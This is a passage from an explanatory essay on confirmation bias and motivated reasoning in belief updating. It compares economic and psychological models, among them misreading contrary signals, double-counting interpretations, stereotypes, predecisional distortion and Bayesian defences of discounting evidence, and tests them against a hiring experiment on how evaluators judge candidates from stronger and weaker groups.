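In the example, about 7% of managers end up certain of the wrong answer. The first score is wrong a quarter of the time. A manager whose first impression was wrong has an 18% chance of never getting back to 50%, compared with 82% for a manager whose first impression was right. Anyone who does return to 50% starts again. Rabin and Schrag put the share who end up certain of the wrong answer at 13% for people who misread half of the contrary signals.

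Weak evidence makes the problem worse. If signals are right only 60% of the time, the threshold falls to 17%, and someone who misreads a quarter of the contrary signals has an 18% chance of ending up certain of the wrong answer. Strong signals are more likely to correct a wrong first impression before it takes hold.

The model has some support from an experiment by Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter, who showed about 90 people blurred pictures that slowly came into focus. Fewer than a quarter of those who started with a very blurred picture identified it, compared with more than half of those who started with a slightly blurred one. Both groups saw the same final image, and nobody had a reason to hope it showed one object rather than another. But Rabin and Schrag point out that people who settle on a guess and stop looking closely would behave the same way without misreading anything.

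The model doesn't explain why people misread signals, and it assumes that someone who is 51% sure misreads as many signals as someone who is 99% sure. It also can't explain why some people overreact when a signal breaks a streak. Wishes don't matter in this model, so a manager who has come to doubt a favourite will start misreading the favourite's good scores.

### Counting an interpretation as evidence

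Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, offer a reason for the misreading. In their model, people read clear signals correctly, but some signals are ambiguous. A person sensibly interprets an ambiguous signal in light of their current belief, but then remembers the interpretation and forgets that the signal was ambiguous. They therefore treat their interpretation as further evidence for that belief.

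A teacher marking an unclear answer can reasonably use the student's earlier work to guess what the student meant. But the teacher might then mistakenly count the resulting good mark as new evidence that the student is able.

Suppose two managers receive these scores: high, low, unclear, unclear, high, unclear, low, low. The clear scores are right 75% of the time, and the unclear ones carry no information. There are two high scores and three low ones, so someone who starts at 50% should end at 25%. A manager who starts just above 50% reads every unclear score as high, remembers five high and three low, and ends at 90%. One who starts just below 50% reads them all as low, remembers two high and six low, and ends at 1%.

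Neither manager discounts a clear low score. The first becomes too confident by inflating unclear scores, which makes the low ones count for less in the total. To an observer, this could easily look like protecting the candidate.

Fryer and colleagues show that this habit is close to the best policy for someone who can't store every detail and needs to act soon. A patient person would do better to interpret some ambiguous signals at random. In a version of the model where signals are numbers instead of verdicts, people's beliefs always converge to something other than the truth.

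Ruzzier and Woo (2022), in *Discrimination with Inaccurate Beliefs and Confirmation Bias*, apply that version to employers who start with a wrong estimate of a group of workers' productivity. An employer pulls each year's output towards the current estimate, then averages the result with that same estimate. In the long run, the first year's output counts for as much as all later years combined. Suppose the employer expects an output of 40 from a worker whose true average is 60, and trusts this expectation as much as one year's results. The estimate will settle at 50 on average, however long the worker stays.

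The best evidence for this kind of double counting is an experiment by John Darley and Paget Gross (1983). Seventy students judged the school abilities of a nine-year-old girl after seeing her play in either a well-off suburb or a poor part of a city. Half of each group also watched the same video of her getting some questions right and others wrong.

| What the students saw | Reading level, poor neighbourhood | Reading level, well-off neighbourhood |
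|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood only | 3.90 | 4.29 |
| Neighbourhood and test video | 3.71 | 4.67 |

The levels are school grades. After watching the same test, the two groups' estimates were almost a whole grade apart, when they should have moved closer together. The students had no apparent stake in the girl's ability. Because the experimenters gave them their expectations, this is a cleaner test than Lord, Ross and Lepper's death penalty study, whose readers had chosen their own side and may have had their own ways of weighing research. But each cell had fewer than 20 students, and Fryer and colleagues note that the video moved the groups apart on only four of eight measures.

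Fryer and colleagues also ran an online experiment in which more than 600 people read summaries of published research on climate change and the death penalty and said what each one showed. Interpretations differed by 0.8 standard deviations between people at opposite ends of the range of prior beliefs. Beliefs about climate change became significantly more spread out, but beliefs about the death penalty did not. More than half of the participants moved further from the average belief on at least one topic, though random changes of mind would also move many people further from it. Because people care about both topics, the experiment can't separate the effect of their expectations from the effect of their wishes.

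### Judging a group by what sets it apart

In both models, people defend their current belief, and it doesn't matter where the belief came from. But the hiring evaluators treated a man from a group with a 60% pass rate differently depending on the women's pass rate. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2015), in *Stereotypes*, explain how a comparison group can affect a judgment like this. (Katherine Coffman worked on both the model and the hiring experiment.)

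On their account, people picture a group by the types that are more common in it than in a comparison group. They measure how representative a type is by dividing its share of the group by its share of the comparison group. For example, 17.4% of Florida's residents are 65 or older, compared with 13.1% of the US population. The ratio is 1.33, the highest for any age band. Older people therefore come to mind first when someone thinks of Florida, even though more than four in five residents are younger.

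One version of the model turns this into a formula:

believed share = true share × (share in the group ÷ share in the comparison group)^s

The believed shares are then rescaled to add up to 100%. The number s measures how strongly a person stereotypes, with s = 0 meaning that their beliefs are accurate. At s = 1, a person would think that about 23% of Florida's residents are over 65.

In the hiring experiment, 60% of men and 40% of women in one pool were above the bar. The ratio of men's share to women's is 1.5 above the bar and 0.67 below it, so the model predicts that evaluators will overestimate men's chances. At s = 1, an evaluator would believe that 77% of the men were above the bar. Evaluators' opening estimates were only about 3 points too high, which corresponds to an s of about one sixth. When 60% of both groups are above the bar, every ratio is 1 and the model predicts no distortion.

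Bordalo and colleagues tested this dependence on the comparison group by showing people a collection of everyday objects beside another collection. When they changed only the second collection, people's estimates of what the first contained shifted towards the types that now distinguished it from the second. In survey data, Americans also exaggerated the differences between Republicans and Democrats, as the model predicts.

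The stereotype model doesn't require people to like or dislike any group, and it predicts that they exaggerate flattering differences as well as unflattering ones. But it describes what people believe about a group before they learn anything about the individual. If two evaluators give the same opening estimate and then follow Bayes' rule, they will agree after every signal, whatever pool the candidate came from. So a stereotype explains the evaluators' opening estimates but not the discounting that followed.

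### Seeing what fits the group

The same contrast can also change how people read new evidence. Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel (2023) showed this in *Seeing What Is Representative*, using imaginary people who belonged to either an orange or a green group. Each person had a value between 0 and 100, averaging 60 in the orange group and 40 in the green one. In each of 75 rounds, participants learned one person's group and then saw a grid of 100 dots for a quarter of a second. The number of black dots was the person's value, but participants had no time to count them. They guessed the value and then saw the right answer. More accurate guesses gave them a better chance of winning $20.

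Even in the second half of the experiment, after dozens of corrections, participants overestimated orange people by 1.8 points on average and underestimated green people by 1.7. These errors are beyond what proper use of the group averages would produce. Three other versions of the task help show where the errors came from.

| Version | People | Error for orange | Error for green |
|---|---|---|---|
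| Group first, then dots | 57 | +1.8 | −1.7 |
| Dots first, then group | 62 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Only one group in the whole experiment | 61 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Group never revealed | 61 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

The error disappeared when participants only ever saw one group, so it depends on the contrast between groups. It also nearly disappeared when participants saw the dots before they learned the group. A distorted belief about the groups would have affected their guesses in either order, so the contrast seems to have changed how participants saw the dots. Reversing the order only helped after some practice, and even then 63% of participants still leaned towards orange people over green ones, compared with 75% when they learned the group first and 49% when they never learned it.

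Under ordinary confirmation bias, someone who expects an orange person to have about 60 dots should see 70 dots as fewer than 70. Esponda and colleagues found no sign of this. Participants' guesses were shifted upwards for orange people and downwards for green ones, by about the same amount across the range.

Participants also relied too little on the group averages and too much on their own glimpse of the dots. The estimates imply that, with both errors combined, guesses for an orange and a green person with 50 dots each would differ by about 7 points. Under Bayes' rule, the gap would be about 9 points, given how blurry the glimpse was. People can therefore misread evidence in a group's favour and still give that group a smaller overall advantage than Bayes' rule would.

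### An early leader

Research on choices between products finds a similar distortion even when people start with almost no reason to prefer either option. In 1996, Russo, Medvec and Meloy asked people to choose between two restaurants they knew nothing about, reading one piece of information at a time and saying which restaurant each piece favoured. People soon had a tentative leader, and they read the next piece as more favourable to it than a control group did. Psychologists call this predecisional distortion, because it happens before people commit to a choice. In a later experiment, Carlson, Meloy and Russo controlled which brand took the early lead by changing the order of the information, and about 70% of people chose that brand.

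Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007), in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*, found that people do the same when they have only one option to judge. The researchers asked 118 students to imagine spending a $150 gift on a pocket computer, and gave them six descriptions of it, one at a time. Four were neutral, one was attractive (useful software) and one was unattractive (a price of $199). The researchers varied whether the attractive or the unattractive one came first. Students who read the attractive one first rated the neutral descriptions 6.1 out of 9 on average, while the others rated them 4.9. In the first group, 48% said they would buy the computer, compared with 22% in the second.

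Some of that difference may be reasonable, because a good battery is worth less to someone who already knows they can't afford the device. The difference in another experiment in the series is harder to justify. Business students read about a lottery with a 2.5% chance of winning $200 and rated how valuable $200 would be to them. Those who read about the prize first gave an average rating of 5.1 out of 9, while those who read about the poor odds first gave 4.2, although $200 is worth the same whatever the odds.

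The experiment closest to hiring is less convincing. Fifty-four students assessed scholarship candidates, and those who leaned towards a candidate after the first item rated the later items more highly. But the researchers let these leanings form naturally, so students who rate everything generously would produce the same result.

This distortion doesn't need a wish at the outset, because people came to the task with no favourite and the researchers could create one by changing the order of the pages. It is less clear whether a wish drives the distortion later. When people choose between restaurants, the leader is the one they like better so far, so liking and expecting are hard to separate. Bond and colleagues argue that people want new information to fit their existing impression, but say they can't tell whether people value this fit for its own sake or because it helps them feel certain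 or saves effort.

Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi (2013), in *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, provide some evidence against a wish to defend the leading option. In three experiments on choices such as cameras and hotels, people sought out reviews that supported their preferred option only after they had chosen it, but they interpreted reviews in its favour both before and after choosing. If they had been trying to protect that option all along, they should have looked for praise of it from the beginning. However, participants said they aimed for a balance of positive and negative reviews, and people can more easily notice which reviews they open than how they interpret them. A wish could therefore have affected their interpretation without affecting their search.

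### Which account fits the hiring results?

To explain Coffman and colleagues' results, a model must predict a gap between equally promising candidates about whom evaluators were initially equally confident. The table compares the observed gaps, in percentage points, with four models' predictions. The predictions assume that evaluators start at 60% and otherwise follow Bayes' rule.

| | One low | Two low | One of each | One high | Two high |
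|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring experiment (standard error) | 1.9 (0.8) | 3.5 (1.3) | 1.5 (0.7) | −0.1 (0.5) | 0.4 (0.8) |
| Contrary signals misread equally often in all pools | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stereotype affects the opening estimate only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast shifts the reading of every signal | 1.9 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Contrary signals misread more often when the groups differ | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

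The model of Rabin and Schrag predicts that evaluators will protect a candidate with a 60% chance after a low score. But evaluators with the same belief should misread the same share of signals in every pool, so the model predicts no gap between the pools (second row). The model of Fryer and colleagues doesn't apply, because it requires ambiguous signals, and these were green plus signs and red minus signs with a stated accuracy of 75%. An early leader can't explain the gap either, because it has the same effect on two evaluators with the same opening estimate.

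The fourth row applies the finding of Esponda and colleagues to test scores. It assumes that the contrast between groups makes every score look slightly better for a candidate from the stronger group, by just enough to produce the gap after one low score. Evaluators should then also be 1.2 points more confident after one high score and 4.0 points more confident after one of each. The results are about 2.6 and 3.6 standard errors below these figures. It is also harder to misperceive a plus sign than the number of dots flashing past.

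The model in the last row combines confirmation bias with contrast. It assumes that evaluators misread 10% of contrary signals when the groups are level and 14% when they differ, because the comparison between groups makes them readier to dismiss an exception. Its predictions are all within about 1.3 standard errors of the results. The mirror-image predictions for the 40% groups also fit. The model predicts a loss of 1.9 points after one high score and 0.6 after one high and one low score, and the experiment found losses of 2.2 and 0.6.

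The good fit is partly by design, since the 4-point difference comes from the result after one low score. The model also can't be literally true at high rates of misreading, because evaluators moved the slider in the correct direction after 92% of signals. If they had misread 40% of contrary signals, as in the manager example, at least a tenth of all their moves would have gone the wrong way. They more likely saw the minus sign correctly and gave it a little less weight, perhaps because it seemed like a fluke in someone from a strong group. Rabin and Schrag expect similar results from a model in which people overlook some contrary evidence instead of misreading it as support.

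Two low scores are the hardest case for any account in which people defend their current view, because the protection grew when evaluators should already have been doubting the candidate. The misreading model can explain this only if some evaluators still favoured the candidate after the first low score, perhaps because they had discounted it. The extra protection should then come entirely from evaluators whose estimates were still above 50%. If evaluators below 50% also discounted the second low score, they were defending their expectations of the group, not their current opinion of the candidate.

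Mixed scores would help distinguish the models if we knew their order. Someone defending an early leader should end with a higher opinion of a candidate after a high score and then a low one than after the reverse, but Coffman and colleagues pooled the two orders. Bond and colleagues also suspect that people distort new information less when it directly contradicts earlier information on the same point. They cite an experiment in which trained raters saw one good and one bad sample of a candidate's work and gave more weight to whichever came last. Repeated scores on a single test can contradict each other in the same way, so an early leader may have had little effect on the hiring evaluators.

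## Can it be rational to discount evidence against a favourite?

People sometimes have good reasons to give unwelcome evidence little weight. A poor reference may come from someone with a grudge, and a failed test may have been a bad test. Several philosophers, economists and psychologists have argued on such grounds that people who seem to protect a favourite may be reasoning well. The favoured candidate here is the claim a person already thinks more likely, except in the hiring experiment, where it is someone from the stronger of two groups.

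### The rule against predictable drift

Bayes' rule implies that a person's belief today must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold after seeing the evidence, each weighted by its probability. This requirement helps to check these arguments. Dorst (2023) calls it Reflection in *Rational Polarization*, and it is also known as the martingale property.

A Bayesian manager who is 60% sure of an applicant should expect to be 60% sure, on average, after seeing the applicant's score. A high score would raise the manager's confidence to 82% and a low one would lower it to 33%, and these average 60% when weighted by their probabilities. A manager who gives low scores half their proper weight will end at 82% or 46%, an average of 66%. This manager can predict, before seeing the score, that it will raise their confidence by an average of 6 points. If they had good reason to expect that rise,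 they should already be 66% sure.

The rule allows unequal reactions to good and bad news. Dorst describes two urns, one with a black and a red marble and the other with two red ones. Someone who starts at 50% on each urn and draws a black marble should become certain that it came from the first, but a red marble should lower their belief in the first urn only to 33%. They will draw black a quarter of the time and red three-quarters of the time, so their average belief stays at 50%. A person can therefore react less to bad news than to good news without bias when the bad news is weaker evidence.

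### Distrusting the source

People often doubt a source because it contradicts them, and this can be rational. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) point out in *Media Bias and Reputation* that a Bayesian who is unsure of a source's quality should think better of it when its reports match what they already expect.

Suppose a reader is 80% sure that claim A is true and its rival B is false. A newspaper is either always right or no better than a coin flip, and the reader thinks these equally likely. If A is true, the chance that the newspaper reports A is 75%, which combines the 50% chance that it is always right with the 25% chance that it is guessing and guesses correctly. If B is true, the chance that it reports A is only 25%.

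| | Before the report | Newspaper reports A | Newspaper reports B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the newspaper is always right | 50% | 62% | 29% |
| Odds on A | 4 | 12 | 1.33 |
| Belief in A | 80% | 92% | 57% |

The reader trusts the newspaper more than twice as much after a welcome report as after an unwelcome one. But the odds on A triple after the welcome report and fall to a third after the unwelcome one. Rational distrust therefore does not by itself make the reader update less against A than in A's favour.

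The reader could easily count the distrust twice by mistake. Having lowered their trust in the newspaper to 29%, they might reassess the report and give it only the weight that such a doubtful source deserves. They would then divide the odds by 1.8 instead of 3 and end at 69%. If they made the same mistake after a welcome report, they would multiply the odds by 4.2. In the Grether regression, the weight would be 1.3 on confirming reports and 0.5 on disconfirming ones. This is the pattern expected of someone protecting a favourite, but it would come from a reader who had no preferred outcome and judged the newspaper correctly.

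The reader's distrust can reasonably carry over to the newspaper's next story. If that story is about an unrelated matter, the reader should give it a likelihood ratio of 4.2 if the first story was welcome and 1.8 if it wasn't. Gentzkow and Shapiro use this effect to explain media bias. Newspapers that want a reputation for quality have a reason to slant their reports towards what their customers already believe, even though this can leave everyone worse off. The slant is smaller in their model when customers get independent evidence of the truth.

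A reader can also have reason to suspect that a newspaper is slanted towards one side. Suppose the bad kind of newspaper always reports B, whatever the facts. A report of B then only halves the odds on A, leaving the reader 67% confident in A, while a report of A proves A. This can justify giving contrary evidence less weight. But the justification depends on what the reader knows about the newspaper, so someone who was undecided about A and knew the same things should discount the report of B just as much.

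People do seem to take account of such slants. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) describes an experiment by Dorfman and colleagues in which volunteers played prospectors choosing between two mines. In one condition, a tycoon sometimes secretly replaced a mine's contents with gold, so gold was weak evidence of a good mine. In another, a bandit sometimes replaced the contents with rocks, so rocks were weak evidence of a bad one. Volunteers learned more from rocks in the tycoon condition than in the bandit condition, as they should. They also leaned towards good news overall, which these interventions don't explain.

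### Blaming a side assumption

When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the theory or in the assumptions that link it to the observation. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory of gravity implied. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept Newton's theory, dropped the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets, and calculated where an unseen one must be. Observers found Neptune in 1846. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, Vulcan, and died convinced that it existed. There was no such planet, and Einstein's theory of gravity later accounted for the oddity.

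Gershman argues that people protect everyday beliefs in this way, and that doing so can be good Bayesian reasoning. He uses a formula by the philosopher Michael Strevens for the simplest case, in which an observation shows that the main claim and the side assumption can't both be true and says nothing else. If h is the probability of the main claim, and a is the probability of the side assumption given that claim, then:

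new belief = h × (1 − a) / (1 − a × h)

Suppose an applicant fails a test. Before the result, the manager was 70% sure that the test was fair, regardless of whether the applicant was good.

| Belief that the applicant is good, before | After | Belief that the test was fair, after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 54% |
| 90% | 73% | 19% |

When the applicant fails the test, the manager who was sure of the applicant blames the test, while the undecided manager mostly blames the applicant. Gershman concludes that a strong prior makes a belief robust. This is true in percentage points, since the sure manager's belief falls by 17 and the undecided manager's by 27. But the formula is Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio of 1 − a, so both managers multiply their odds by 0.3. The failure is weaker evidence only for a manager who already had more doubt about the test.

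The formula also assumes that an unfair test was certain to fail the applicant. If an unfair test instead gives good and poor applicants alike an even chance of passing, the confident manager's estimate should fall to 61%, not 73%. An excuse helps a favourite only to the extent that it made the bad result likely. Gershman defends the formula's assumption by arguing that people expect causes to be few and to have definite effects, so they take seriously the excuses that fit what happened. That may describe people well, but a manager who thinks of an excuse after seeing the result still has to ask how probable the excuse was beforehand, because many excuses that fit the result perfectly were very unlikely.

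The formula implies that repeated failures of one kind should hurt a favourite less than the same number of varied ones, though Gershman doesn't draw this out. Suppose the applicant fails three times, and that an unfair test always fails this applicant. If all three failures are on the same test, that test being unfair would explain them all, and the confident manager can stay at 73%. If they are on three separate tests, each with its own 70% chance of being fair, all three would have to be unfair to excuse the failures, and the manager should drop to 20%.

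Research on stereotypes that Gershman reviews fits this. Weber and Crocker (1983) found that people changed their view of a group more when evidence against a stereotype was spread across several members than when the same evidence was concentrated in a few. People can easily set aside a few striking exceptions as a special type. They could be reasoning correctly, or just making an excuse to keep their view.

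Blaming a side assumption for contrary evidence makes a favoured view immune to evidence when no result could count against the excuse. Astronomers explained Uranus's irregular orbit by proposing an unseen planet, Neptune, and this was a good excuse because they could look for the planet and might have found nothing. Conspiracy theorists often treat anyone who rebuts them as part of the plot, so every check on the first excuse requires another. Each new excuse ought to lower their confidence in the theory further, and someone whose confidence never falls in this way has stopped responding to evidence.

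Discounting evidence is also suspect when people do it only for unwelcome results. Gershman cites work by Thomas Gilovich in which people were more likely to dismiss an outcome that looked like a fluke if it was a loss. He takes this as support for the Bayesian account, because people thought the feedback was invalid. But a lucky win is equally invalid feedback, so a Bayesian would discount it too. Similarly, Chance and colleagues (2011) gave some people an IQ test with the answers printed at the bottom. These people scored higher, and wrongly predicted that they would also score higher on a later test. Gershman suggests that a strong belief in their own ability led them to reject the idea that the answers had helped, but this kind of explanation could account for almost any flattering conclusion.

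Gershman claims only that resistance to contrary evidence doesn't by itself prove irrationality. He says that to test the account, researchers would first have to establish separately what side assumptions people have in mind and how likely they think those assumptions are, and that nobody has yet done this systematically.

### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

People also tend to check unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly (2008) distinguishes this habit from a cruder one he calls Kripkean dogmatism, after a puzzle posed by Saul Kripke. A dogmatist who believes that the death penalty deters murder reasons that any evidence to the contrary must be misleading, and so ignores it. But that evidence may remove the justification for the belief, and the dogmatist would then have no reason to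 ignore it.

Kelly also argues that the order in which evidence arrives should make no difference to what it is reasonable to believe. If two equally reliable experts disagree, a dogmatist will believe whichever one they happen to visit first and dismiss the other. Kelly uses the same argument against Lord, Ross and Lepper's suggestion that their readers could justifiably give more credence to studies that agreed with well-founded views. The newspaper reader in the earlier example could rate a confirming report as more reliable without breaking Kelly's principle, because the mirror-image updates cancel, but counting that rating twice does break it.

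Someone who looks for flaws in contrary evidence is in a better position than a dogmatist, who rejects it because it contradicts what they believe. Kelly imagines that Cebes, a character in Plato's dialogues, doubts that souls are immortal and hears Socrates argue that they are. Cebes is a dogmatist if he rejects the argument on the grounds that its conclusion is false. But if his doubt leads him to examine the argument closely and he finds a real equivocation, that is as good a reason for him to reject it as it would be for anyone else.

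The same goes for explanations. Suppose a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour. A believer in deterrence will accept this as support and move on, while a sceptic will look for another cause. If the sceptic finds a plausible one, the figures should persuade them less, because how strongly evidence supports a theory depends on which alternatives a person knows of. The two people then have the same data but different evidence in Kelly's broad sense, which includes the alternatives they have thought of. The order in which people encounter data can therefore affect what evidence they end up with, although it shouldn't affect what they conclude from that evidence.

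Kelly accepts that this defence has a limit. People who know they search unevenly also know which side the flaws and explanations they find are likely to favour, so they should be less confident. He compares this to hearing about a man called Leopold only from someone who leaves out anything good. A poor opinion of Leopold is reasonable until you learn that your source was selective.

The correction is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an unwelcome study has a serious flaw, and a careful reader would find the flaw half the time if it exists. If the reader finds one, the study is worthless. If the reader finds nothing, which happens 75% of the time, the chance of a flaw falls to 33%, and the study deserves more weight than before. Averaged over both outcomes, the chance of a flaw is still 50%, so there is no drift. A welcome study that nobody has checked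 keeps its full 50% chance of a flaw. Readers protect their view if they treat the unchecked study as sound or ignore a failed search for flaws.

### When the right reaction is unclear

Dorst thinks Kelly's defence leaves out too many people, because many of us know we are drifting. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Oxford and Harvard for graduate school. Most students at Oxford accepted the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, and most at Harvard rejected it. Cohen could predict which view he would adopt after choosing, although the choice was no evidence about the distinction. Adopting the predicted view looks irrational under the rule against predictable drift.

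Dorst replies that the rule holds only if people can always tell how they ought to respond to their evidence, which they sometimes can't. In his example, Haley sees a string of letters with gaps. The letters can be completed to make a word if a fair coin landed heads, but not if it landed tails. She has seven seconds to look for a word. If she finds one, she knows that the coin landed heads. If she doesn't, she may be missing something obvious. Dorst argues that a string with a hidden word often looks like a word, and that she should respond to this even though she can't be sure she has seen it.

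| What happens | Chance | Belief in heads, ordinary Bayesian | Belief in heads, Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a word and she finds it | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| There is a word and she misses it | 25% | 33% | 67% |
| There is no word | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Average | | 50% | 58% |

In Dorst's model, Haley is never further from the truth than the ordinary Bayesian and is sometimes closer, so she has good reason to try the puzzle. But she can predict that her belief in heads will rise by 8 percentage points on average. After a long series of puzzles, she will go from 50% confident to almost certain that more than half the coins landed heads.

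Dorst concedes that this long-run result fails the strictest standard of rationality, because at the start Haley wouldn't trust her final self to decide for her. The result assumes that she forgets each string after the puzzle, and that each step need improve her expected accuracy only on the questions she cares about. Dorst compares the outcome to a tragedy, in which sensible steps add up to a journey that isn't sensible. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, defends the orthodox rule against him.

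The simple model also depends on Haley doubting her own reactions. There is always a word when she ends at 67% and never one when she ends at 33%, so if she knew that she always reacted correctly, she could infer the answer from her own confidence. A person who kept a record of past puzzles would gradually learn how far to trust these hunches, and would then have to correct the drift, much as Kelly says.

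Dorst tested whether people drift in this way. Some participants saw solvable strings when a coin landed heads, and others when it landed tails. After four puzzles, the first group's average belief in heads was 57.7% and the second group's was 36.3%. Other participants drew marbles from urns whose contents they knew, so their evidence was strong or weak but never ambiguous. Their two groups also moved apart, but by significantly less. This makes it unlikely that people were simply underreacting to all weak evidence. The drift could still have been irrational, because people may underreact specifically to a failed search, forgetting that finding nothing is also evidence.

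Dorst treats the search for flaws in a study as a puzzle of the same kind. Finding a flaw is clear evidence, but finding none leaves the reader unsure whether there is one. In his example, a reader is 25% sure that guns increase safety. If she checks a study that supports the claim for flaws, she can expect to end up 24.2% sure. Small shifts like this add up. People are often better at spotting flaws in arguments they disagree with, so a reader who wants only accuracy will often choose to check the unwelcome study. When Dorst simulated two groups of such readers over 300 studies, their opinions moved steadily apart.

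His account fits the finding that getting people to check both sides equally reduces bias, while urging them to be accurate does little. It also implies that unequal scrutiny is a poor lifelong policy, even if it is the best choice on each occasion.

### Why wishes and priors can leave identical data

These defences create a problem for anyone who wants to catch a wish at work. In the model that Thaler uses, a wish acts like an extra signal, so in odds it is one more number to multiply by:

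posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × wish

The three readers below have all just read a report that A is false, and now say they are 57% sure of A.

| Reader | Belief in A before | How often they think the source is right | Wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | 80% | 75% | None |
| Wishful | 67% | 75% | Doubles the odds on A |
| Distrustful | 67% | 60% | None |

A researcher can't tell the three readers apart by their final beliefs. Asking for their opinions before they read the report identifies the first reader. The other two both moved from 67% to 57% after the same report, and they differ only in how reliable they think the source is. Asking them about its reliability may not distinguish them, because what people want to be true can change which sources they trust.

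In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* (2018), the political scientists Druckman and McGrath argue that most of the evidence that wishes shape beliefs about climate change could also come from people who want to be accurate but trust different sources. They call this the observational equivalence problem. For example, Bolsen and Druckman told people that scientists agree about human-caused warming. Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans became more convinced, but knowledgeable Republicans didn't. This last group may have been defending their side, or they may have had little faith in climate scientists.

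Even a backfire effect doesn't prove that people are reasoning wishfully. Zhou showed Republicans eight messages in favour of government action on climate change, and three of them reduced support. But someone who thinks a speaker is well informed and has goals opposed to their own has good reason to do the reverse of what the speaker advises. Druckman and McGrath claim that wishful reasoning is hard to identify, not that it is rare. Telling it apart from distrust matters in practice, because persuading a distrustful reader takes a source they find credible, while persuading a wishful one takes a different motive.

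To avoid this problem, researchers have to control everything that could affect updating other than what participants want to believe. Barron fixed the priors and the accuracy of the signals, Kim randomised who felt hostile, and Thaler sent messages that carried no information. But participants may not believe the accuracies they are told. Someone who thinks a 75% signal is right only 65% of the time will seem to update too little.

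### The hiring evaluators

Coffman and colleagues' experiment largely rules out these defences. Evaluators knew each group's pass rate, which made the other group irrelevant, and they knew how accurate the signals were. An evaluator who doubted the stated accuracy would have updated less after every signal, positive or negative, in every pool. Distrust could explain the results only if evaluators mainly distrusted signals that went against the stronger group or favoured the weaker one, and did so only when the groups differed, but nothing they knew about the computer could justify that pattern.

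A bad score may be one of the 25% of signals that are wrong, but the likelihood ratio already allows for this. For a candidate with a 60% chance of being above the bar, a negative signal is wrong 33% of the time and a positive one only 18%, so evaluators were right to find the negative one more suspicious. But a negative signal is wrong exactly when the candidate is above the bar, so the 33% chance of an error equals the 33% belief that Bayes' rule prescribes. Someone who lowers their belief to 33% and then raises it again because the signal may be a fluke has counted the possibility of error twice, as the newspaper reader might.

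A red minus sign also gave evaluators nothing to scrutinise. Some may have found it ambiguous how far such a signal should move them, but it would have been just as ambiguous in the level pools.

The rule against predictable drift lets us identify the error without assuming anything about how evaluators do the arithmetic. Two evaluators with the same opening estimate of the same kind of candidate should have the same estimate on average after one signal. The gaps that Coffman and colleagues report after positive and negative signals imply that evaluators ended about 0.8 points higher on average for a candidate from a 60% group when the other group was weaker, and about 1 point lower for a candidate from a 40% group when the other group was stronger. Each figure is only about two standard errors from zero, but both go in the direction we would expect from the comparison between the groups.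 An evaluator who knew of this tendency could have corrected for it before seeing any scores.
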